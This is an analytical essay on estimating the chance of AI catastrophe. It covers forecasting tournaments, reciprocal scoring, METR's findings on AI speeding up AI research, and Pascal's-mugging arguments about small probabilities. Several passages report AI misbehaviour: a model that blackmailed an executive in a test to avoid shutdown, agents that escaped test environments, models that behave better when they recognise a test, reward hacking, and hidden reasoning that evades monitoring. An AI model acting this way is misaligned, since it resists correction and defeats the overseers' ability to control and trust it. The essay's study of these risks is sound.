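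A forecaster can estimate some risks by counting similar cases, as car insurers do, but extinction by AI has no similar cases to count. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that if today's AI had caused enough deaths to form a trend, that trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But it would describe only today's AI, which is not what worries people.

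A forecaster can also calculate from a theory, which works well for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones, then use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of machines and the people who govern them.

The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgement, which deserves only as much trust as her record supports. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we would need about a hundred million questions to tell the two apart confidently by the logarithmic score, and about a trillion by the Brier score.

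These numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and the other questions add noise that obscures the difference. Testing only events that the cautious forecaster rated at 1% is far quicker. If none of 300 unrelated events of this kind happened, she would very likely be exaggerating, because a true 1% chance would produce that result only about 5% of the time. But this test can detect her exaggeration only for the kinds of event on the list. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they say that skill may not carry over from one kind of event to another. For example, a brilliant record of predicting elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year.

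Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to forecast it. They deliberately leave aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to make the case. This is a defensible rule about the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is low.

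In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty cuts both ways. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. But that claim compares the probability of extinction with and without restrictions, and they have just said nobody can estimate such probabilities. They want policies that make sense over a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

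Another problem with giving up numbers is that people still describe risk in words, which can hide how much risk they mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as proof that such numbers communicate badly, but without the number, nobody would have known how much risk her optimism allowed for.

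Nobody has shown that either estimate, 0.38% or 3%, is calibrated, and a minister who quotes one as if it were a measurement is misleading people. The figures are still useful as a record of what informed people believe and how much they disagree. A minister who ignores them will still act on some estimate, probably his own, and may never state it.

### Asking "what if?"

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledged that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about extinction, because feedback comes slowly and nobody is sure which early events to watch. Researchers have suggested several alternatives.

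One approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, because a single probability can hide a disagreement. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters in 1997. One thinks the North Korean regime has a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other swaps the two numbers. Both therefore give an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007. Asking about each step reveals the disagreement and lets someone score part of the answer early.

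Governments would most like to know how a policy would change the risk, but conditional forecasts can mislead them about this. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of compulsory masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still expect more deaths with a mask rule than without one.

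The same could happen with a treaty to slow AI. Suppose it is equally likely that AI is dangerous or fairly safe. If it is dangerous, governments have an 80% chance of signing a treaty, which would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. If it is fairly safe, they have a 10% chance of signing one, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The treaty halves the risk in both cases. But the probability of catastrophe is 8.9% given that governments sign a treaty and 4.5% given that they don't, because a treaty is evidence that AI is dangerous.

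Karger and colleagues would avoid this by telling forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else is unchanged. In the example, the answers would then be 5.25% with the treaty and 10.5% without it. This removes the confusion, but nobody can score the answers, because the world will either have the treaty or not.

### Watching for early signs

Another substitute is to forecast earlier events that bear on the catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such forecasts, though for preparing for economic disruption, not for estimating the chance of extinction. They warn that the exact definitions in a forecasting question matter. When they wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

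An early sign is useful only if worried and unworried people give it clearly different probabilities. If worried people give an event a 40% chance and unworried people give it 35%, then seeing it happen multiplies the odds that the worried are right by only 40/35, or about 1.14. Most of the 45 short-range questions in the tournament seem to have been like this.

A better question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. Several years without such a statement would therefore do little to show which group was right. Even a result favouring the experts would be evidence about when such machines arrive, and at most indirect evidence about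 whether they will kill everyone.

### Predicting the other forecasters

The tournament used the boldest substitute, reciprocal scoring, for its longest-range questions. Forecasters win money by coming close to the median answer of another group of good forecasters. If a forecaster expects that group to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with one another can cheat by all giving an answer that takes no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. In the example, serious modelling would give an answer of 500 million. But if all three say zero without doing any work, they still win, and nobody gains by changing her answer. The scheme works if everyone knows that at least one of the others is conscientious,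 because guessing zero is then likely to lose. Karger and colleagues therefore want to use people with strong records and keep the teams apart.

In a June 2021 test of the method, 1,284 people forecast end-of-month outcomes such as Covid-19 cases, share prices and the weather. One group could win $100 for the best Brier scores, another could win it for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group rewarded for Brier scores, −0.52 for the group rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for Brier scores.

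This is good evidence that the method works over four weeks. The superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing on Brier scores, so the people trying to match them were predicting forecasts that would soon be checked against outcomes. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predict one another's estimates of how 13 policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The researchers think the resulting ranking holds up well in hindsight, though nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government never adopted.

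Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other participants' answers, and for extinction those answers are never checked against outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower chances of extinction from every cause. They may have had better judgement, but it is also easier to predict people who think as you do, and the superforecasters, who gave low estimates, outnumbered the experts and were less likely to drop out. If most of a group shares a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the next tournament will have a further problem, because the 2022 medians are now public. A forecaster could start from the published median of 0.38%, adjust it a little for recent news, and have a good chance of winning the prize without having thought about extinction.

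## How much of the argument about AI catastrophe has been tested since 2016?

A forecaster can predict AI's abilities very well and still be wrong about its dangers, so it is more useful to check the argument for catastrophe one step at a time. In a talk published on Idle Words, Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". The technology has changed a great deal since then, and researchers now run experiments on several of the steps.

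The table covers Cegłowski's six premises and the two he left out: that a machine's goals are unlikely to match human values, and that a machine with a large enough lead could dominate the world.

| Step | Known in 2016 | Seen by December 2026 | Still inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking minds exist | Certain | Certain | Nothing |
| A machine could do what a brain does | Most people accepted it in principle | Machines do much intellectual work without copying a brain | Whether they will do all of it |
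| Intelligence can exceed the human level | Programs beat people at chess and Go | Machines prove theorems that people had failed to prove | How far beyond people they can go |
| Computers can get much faster | Physical limits were far off | Better algorithms brought much of the recent progress | How much more progress is possible |
| Machine minds develop at machine speed | True of calculation | Developers train new models in months | Whether slow experiments will hold them back |
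| Machines will improve themselves | A few early attempts | AI speeds up AI research under human direction | Runaway improvement without people |
| Their goals will not match ours | Mostly thought experiments | Models misbehave in tests, and sometimes outside them | Lasting goals that training can't correct |
| They could overpower humanity | No evidence | Agents handle money and persuade people | Nearly all of it |

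### How able are the machines?

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would take. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR's range for the last figure was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

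When the record was sixteen hours, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, which is little use to anyone who needs reliable work. He also pointed out that the tasks are all in software, and doubted that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. The objection about software is somewhat weaker now that machines have solved famous problems in mathematics, but a computer can check the answers in mathematics, as it can in software. Lee notes that in many jobs it isn't clear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

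The best evidence that these abilities are general is how the models acquire them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the main step in building a model as training it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. As OpenAI's models got better at this task, they became able to hold a fluent conversation, then to reason step by step, then to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Nobody programmed these abilities in separately. Pachocki also stresses that nobody could tell beforehand how good at prediction a model would have to be before each ability appeared. This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of what the next models will do, whether they predict a cure for cancer or a catastrophe.

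### Do machines improve machines?

In Cegłowski's story, a joke-telling robot rewrites itself over a weekend while its makers are at home. Nobody has seen anything like that, but there is now evidence about a slower version with people in charge. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks in 2026.

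*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's main conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, mainly by assisting people. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

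Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

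The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher figure from Anthropic's staff. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that is right, a twelvefold gain in researchers' productivity has so far only doubled the pace of progress. In Benthall's version of Bostrom's model, this would mean that effort has risen steeply but recalcitrance has cancelled most of the gain, perhaps because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. But people may exaggerate how much a tool helps them, and the newest model may not have had time to show its full effect.

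An earlier METR experiment had more modest results. Volunteers competing to train a small language model as fast as possible had made 82 improvements, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two others turned out to be noise. Developers have since built stronger models, so this is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but it does show that outsiders can test self-improvement by measuring how much AI models speed up training on a limited budget.

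### Is progress speeding up?

Pachocki measures progress by log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the text that came next rose from about 37% to 47%.

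*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

The acceleration could have more ordinary causes than an intelligence explosion, though it looks like the start of one. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, so two years of ordinary human research produced gains all at once. Pachocki gives a similar account from OpenAI, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and only a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure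 of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little text to test on.

The measure also misses much of what makes a model capable, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train models to solve problems and act as assistants (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (another name for log-perplexity), but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, less than o3, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

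Other measures suggest an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time models that reason step by step arrived. Progress on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a straight line.

Progress has probably sped up, and AI is probably part of the reason. But in an explosion, each speed-up has to bring about the next, and a single doubling of pace is equally consistent with an explosion and a one-time speed-up. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, it will make ten years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the next five years. If it starts at twice the old pace and doubles its speed every year, it will make 62 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32).

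### Do their goals diverge from what people want?

In 2016 the case for this step rested mainly on thought experiments about paperclips. Developers now have real misbehaviour to study. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives an example from one of Anthropic's tests, in which a model blackmailed an executive about a supposed affair to stop him from shutting it down. In 2026 AI agents also got out of test environments and hacked other computer systems.

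Nobody asked the model to protect itself, so it was not simply carrying out its instructions. But its behavior is weak evidence of a lasting goal of survival. The model was trained on human writing, which includes many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, and it may have been continuing one. People who worry about AI can fairly answer that the harm to the executive is the same under either explanation.

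More capable models don't seem to behave worse on the whole. ITHome's account of Kaplan's article reports scores for four recent Anthropic models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores run from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the larger models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better because they recognise the test. Kaplan also accepts that a more capable model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor.

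Reinforcement learning can also cause a model's goals to go wrong. Developers reward a model for scoring well on a task, and if the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Kaplan warns that developers might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning if they had to limit the earlier stage of training.

The evidence supports the claim that current training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want. It does not yet support the stronger claim the argument depends on, that these failures will survive better training and grow into significant problems in much more powerful AI systems.

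### Could a machine win?

Cegłowski objected to the last step because an AI without a body would have to persuade people to act for it, and intelligence might not be enough for that. His example was that Stephen Hawking couldn't talk his cat into a carrier. Gray, who wrote MIRI's reply to the talk, answered that an internet connection is enough. With one, a program can trade shares, rent computers, copy itself and hire people, including for physical tasks such as putting a cat in a carrier.

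Gray was right about the means. In 2025, Kelsey Piper wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that AI agents had run vending machines and social media accounts, organised events and persuaded people to give them a lot of money, though they weren't good at it.

People still rely on analogies for the step from there to defeating humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence with a modern army facing one from the 1800s. Piper prefers to compare it with a parent facing a five-year-old who can't see why the superglue on his hands gives him away. Cegłowski's analogy was the Australian soldiers who set out to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s and lost. Each of these is a real case in which one side was cleverer, but the cleverer side didn't always win. Gray replied to the emu example that repeated encounters favour the cleverer side, as they have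 with people and rats. That seems right over a long enough period, but a long struggle would also give people time to notice it.

### Scoring Cegłowski

Cegłowski's argument from "actual AI" was that successful systems came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, not from radical advances in algorithms. He added that the only way to improve such a network was to retrain it on more data. His description of the method has held up well, and Pachocki still describes AI as the product of one simple process applied to a very large amount of text. But Cegłowski took this as a reason not to expect general intelligence, which the same process went on to produce. He was also wrong about algorithms. According to McCandlish in ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, much recent progress came from better algorithms and not only from more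 computing. Gray had not foreseen this either. He replied that Cegłowski might be right about data, but that people should start preparing anyway.

Cegłowski argued that he couldn't make himself the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived by finding the part of his brain that was good at neurosurgery and repeatedly operating on it. Brains are too tangled for that, he thought, and artificial minds might be too. Gray thought a machine could patch its own code and restart, or quickly build a "child". In practice, AI has helped to build its successors, and neither the machines nor their developers had to find the intelligent part of the network and strengthen it. The objection therefore fails against self-improvement in general, but it still counts against self-improvement over a weekend, because each new generation has to be trained.

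The argument from childhood has held up worst. Cegłowski expected that an AI would have to learn from people at human speed, and that raising it might take decades. Gray replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. By Gray's arithmetic, a machine that learned from one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026.

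Cegłowski argued against the paperclip maximiser on the grounds that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. He was right about the models built so far. Piper describes the friendly assistant that people talk to as enormously complicated and messy, with bizarre behaviours, which is nothing like a machine with one simple goal. But Cegłowski also expected a complicated machine to be harmless, and to write poems about paperclips instead of making them. Gray pointed out that complex goals need not be humane, and the blackmail test supports him.

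Another of Cegłowski's reasons not to worry was his claim that people can't build anything right, not even a secure webcam, and so could hardly give a machine the right values on the first attempt.

### Scoring Gray

Gray ended his reply with five propositions and said that ceasing to believe any of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. Few people on either side have made their views so easy to check.

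1. *A machine can grow more powerful without growing more benevolent.* This is a claim about what is possible, so the falling misalignment scores don't refute it. Developers work hard to make their larger models behave. The tests that would show whether benevolence comes free with intelligence would leave that work out.
2. *Other things being equal, more computing ability brings more power.* Machines have certainly become more able as developers spent more on computing, though GPT-4.5 is a reminder that other things are often not equal. Whether ability brings power over people is the untested last step again.
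3. *Computing ability can feed self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.* The feedback has begun, but the speed is unproven. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for the length of software tasks at about 3.5 months, down from 7. That is 15 weeks, which sounds like a win for Gray, but most of the progress behind it came from human researchers and larger budgets. Anthropic's pace of improvement, which is closer to what he meant, took about a year to double.
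4. *There are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that approximately maximise whatever objective they are given.* Gray was right about the incentives for agents. Piper describes billions of dollars going into "AI employees". Whether these agents maximise anything is much less clear.
5. *It is easier to build a general problem solver without empathy than with it.* Gray was imagining engineers who write a problem solver and then have to add the empathy. What happened was stranger. They trained machines on human writing, which is full of both kindness and cruelty, and then trained them again to be helpful. Nobody knows whether the result has anything that deserves the name of empathy.

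None of the five claims has turned out to be false, so Gray has no reason yet to change sides. But only the claim about incentives is close to fully confirmed, and the claim about empathy may have addressed the wrong question.

### Three readings of the same evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares think the evidence is already sufficient. Piper finds three explicit premises in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. She accepts the first. She was uncertain whether people could shape what a superintelligence wants, and reading the book didn't resolve that. Current training often goes badly wrong, but developers can make some behaviour reliable, since an AI answers "four" every time she asks it for 2 + 2.

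Piper's main complaint is that the book relies on two further premises it barely defends. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that simply answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The second is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. She thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is over the first, because people who aren't worried imagine a much better ChatGPT. Perhaps somebody could build such a system, and the idea is no less coherent than before, but it looks less relevant now that companies are spending their money on agents.

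Either side of the debate over whether to wait for more evidence before acting can cite the events of 2026. Warning signs kept coming, as the people who wanted to study AI further had expected. Yudkowsky compares the situation to an aeroplane with an even chance of crashing, which you would ground before calling in the engineers. The analogy is persuasive if the chance is even, but the other side disputes those odds.

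Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who object to numerical estimates of extinction risk, read the evidence very differently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is trivial. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" (quoted by Stephens in a post also titled *AI as Normal Technology*). They discuss accidents, misuse and misalignment, but recommend resilience and reducing uncertainty over measures designed for a humanlike adversary.

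The slow pace at which AI changes working life is some strong evidence for the view that AI is a normal technology. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still could not do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end without supervision, not even a translator's. Many readers moved towards the normal-technology view when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. To its credit, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called this strange and asked how good anyone's evidence could be if one product changed their mind.

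By the same standard, a single good year for AI doesn't refute them, but then what would change *their* minds? In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and that he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. METR published its findings about Anthropic four months later. A doubled pace with people still in charge is probably not a discontinuity. But the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is largely about whether a discontinuity is coming, so a framework that applies only until then can't settle it.

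Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he set out the dangers at length but said he did not mean to communicate certainty "or even likelihood". He acknowledged that AI might advance more slowly than he expected, or that the risks might not materialise. He takes catastrophe seriously but faults people who argue from first principles that it is nearly certain. In a passage that appears in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he accuses some of them of thinking in a "quasi-religious way" and of demanding extreme actions without enough evidence. Cegłowski covered the same theme in a section headed "Religion 2.0".

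Mowshowitz objects that Amodei is posing as the sensible middle between two sides that are not equally wrong. Amodei's complaint about religion doesn't answer anyone's argument. He has a better point about evidence, since nobody has tested the steps that would make doom nearly certain. But he has to meet the same standard. In a later essay, he wrote that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Someone who can't show that a superintelligence will be hostile can't show that careful management will keep it friendly either. Amodei also runs a company that is building these systems, although by September he was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

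### What are the early steps worth?

Suppose that in 2016 a reader gave these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

- Machines become generally able: 40%.
- They speed up AI research substantially: 50%.
- Their goals diverge from ours in a way that people fail to correct: 50%.
- The result is an existential catastrophe: 20%.

Multiplying them gives 2%. By December 2026 she regards the first two as settled. That leaves 50% × 20%, or 10%, so she should be five times as worried as she was, even though she has learned nothing about whether a machine could defeat humanity. Anyone who laughed at the early steps in 2016 and has not become more worried since owes an explanation. (The same arithmetic raises Carlsmith's estimate by much less, because he already thought the early steps likely.)

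But more evidence about the early steps, such as another famous theorem or another doubling of Anthropic's pace, can't raise her total above 10%, even if it makes her certain of those steps. If she also became certain that machines' goals would diverge, the total would reach at most 20%, her figure for the last step.

She shouldn't also raise her 20% just because the people who gave the warning have been right so far. That figure already assumed that the early steps had happened, so she should raise it only if she had failed to imagine properly what such a world would be like, as Silver may have failed to imagine a Trump who kept winning. Amodei expected very capable machines as well, so she can't use their arrival to decide whether to believe him or Yudkowsky about what happens next.

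Evidence about goals would change her estimate most, such as whether models behave as well when every sign indicates that nobody is testing them. If they didn't, and better training failed to help, she might raise her probability for that step from 50% to 80%, which would make the total 16%. If training improved so much that she lowered it to 10%, the total would be 2%, the same as in 2016, although the machines would be far more powerful.

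## How sure must one be before acting on such an argument?

Most people who insure a house against fire do not expect it to burn down. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any year. Fire costs the owner an average of $300 a year, but she may sensibly pay $400 a year for insurance because losing her home would hurt her far more than the yearly bill does.

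Someone can think that the argument for expecting an AI catastrophe is probably wrong and still want to act on it. How sure they need to be depends on what they propose to do.

### What a small probability can justify

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A hypothetical $10 billion safety programme would remove one hundredth of whatever chance there is that AI will kill all 8 billion people now alive.

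| Chance of extinction without the programme | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 3% (AI specialists in the 2022 tournament) | 2.4 million | about $4,200 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | about $33,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08 | $125 billion |

American regulators often impose costs of around $10 million to prevent one death. By that standard, the programme is worth paying for if the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 80,000. The specialists and the superforecasters could therefore agree to fund it without resolving their disagreement.

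People might not agree that the programme would remove a hundredth of the risk. If it would remove none, the money is wasted even if catastrophe is certain. If it would push developers to work more secretly, it could lead to deaths. People argue much more about how likely the catastrophe is than about how much the programme would change the risk, although the decision to fund it depends equally on both.

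The table counts only people who are already alive, whereas Cegłowski's talk on Idle Words attacks calculations that count everyone who might ever live. He quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines one teardrop of joy for each future life, enough to refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. If so much is at stake, Cegłowski says, it is not rational to work on any other problem, including malaria and war. He compares this with communism, under which people heard that they had to fix the world before they could have basic comforts.

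People do make such calculations. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes one from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. It starts with an estimate that 10⁵² happy people could live in the future and gives this a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ expected people. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ is then worth 10²⁸ lives, or about a billion billion times the number of people now alive. Cegłowski's complaint is a good objection to this calculation, but it does not apply to the table, where the largest number is the population of the Earth.

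### The man who forgot his gun

The best-known illustration of what can go wrong is Bostrom's own. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun. He offers instead to come back tomorrow with ten times what is in Pascal's wallet if Pascal hands it over. Pascal refuses and, when asked, puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly answers that the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

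The mugger now claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension, with which he can give Pascal any number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for it, so Pascal would give up one day for an expected 100. Pascal cares only about the expected number of happy days and can find no mistake in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

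Pascal's mistake may be that he agreed to a single probability for promises of every size. When the offer was in money, his credence fell as the promise grew. If it had kept falling at least as fast as the promises grew, the mugger could never have won by promising more. There is a decent reason for it to fall, since a liar can name a larger number as easily as a smaller one, but it is hard to show that it must always fall fast enough.

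*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) makes the mugger harder to dismiss by removing the magic. The mugger, now in a pub, asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's survival. If 10⁵² people could live in the future, a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that buying him the pint will save them is worth a trillion lives in expectation. The natural answer is that not buying the pint might save them too, and the two chances cancel out unless someone has a reason to think one is more likely than the other. With a laboratory building powerful AI, people do have reasons, good or bad, to think some acts are more dangerous than others.

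### Should anyone take the bet?

A few philosophers think Pascal was right to pay, or at least that refusing has worse consequences than it seems to. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund research that has a minute chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the distant future. He uses "fanaticism" for the view that however small the chance, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the certain benefit. He admits that his own intuition is against this view.

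One of Wilkinson's arguments, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, moves in small steps from the certainty of saving one life. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% is surely better. Saving vastly more than that, with the probability again multiplied by 99.9999%, seems better still. After about 14 million of these steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in a million, but if every step was an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who refuses the last gamble has to say that at least one step was not an improvement, even though it barely lowered the probability and vastly increased the number of lives that could be saved. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism.

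Wilkinson thinks other arguments are stronger. According to one, people who reject fanaticism must let their choice between two options depend on remote events that neither option can affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. A donor choosing between bed nets and physics might then have to consult an Egyptologist, which would be odd. Wilkinson later defended this argument against two critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

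He also distrusts our intuitions about small chances. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people round 1% down to zero, their feeling that they may ignore a chance of 1 in a quadrillion is weak evidence that they may.

Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, disagrees and would treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The usual case for maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run, but people live only once and not for long. Someone who keeps accepting bets like the mugger's will almost certainly die poor without having won any of them. Wilkinson replies that this is a good reason for caution with one's own life but a weaker one in ethics,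 because many people make moral choices, and a policy that rarely succeeds for any one of them may still benefit the world overall.

Thorstad lists some suggestions for where to set the cut-off. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion. Monton's cut-off would have let Pascal keep his wallet, but the probability Pascal gave was only five times smaller than the cut-off. If he had been slightly less suspicious and said 1 in a quadrillion, he would have had to pay.

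A cut-off also causes trouble when an outcome can be divided into many unlikely ones. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. Everyone should want to play, since the worst result is losing a dollar. But if N is large enough, each result is too unlikely to count, and a player who ignores them all has nothing left to consider. Pruss offers a repair, but Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to accepting bets much like the mugger's or to circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

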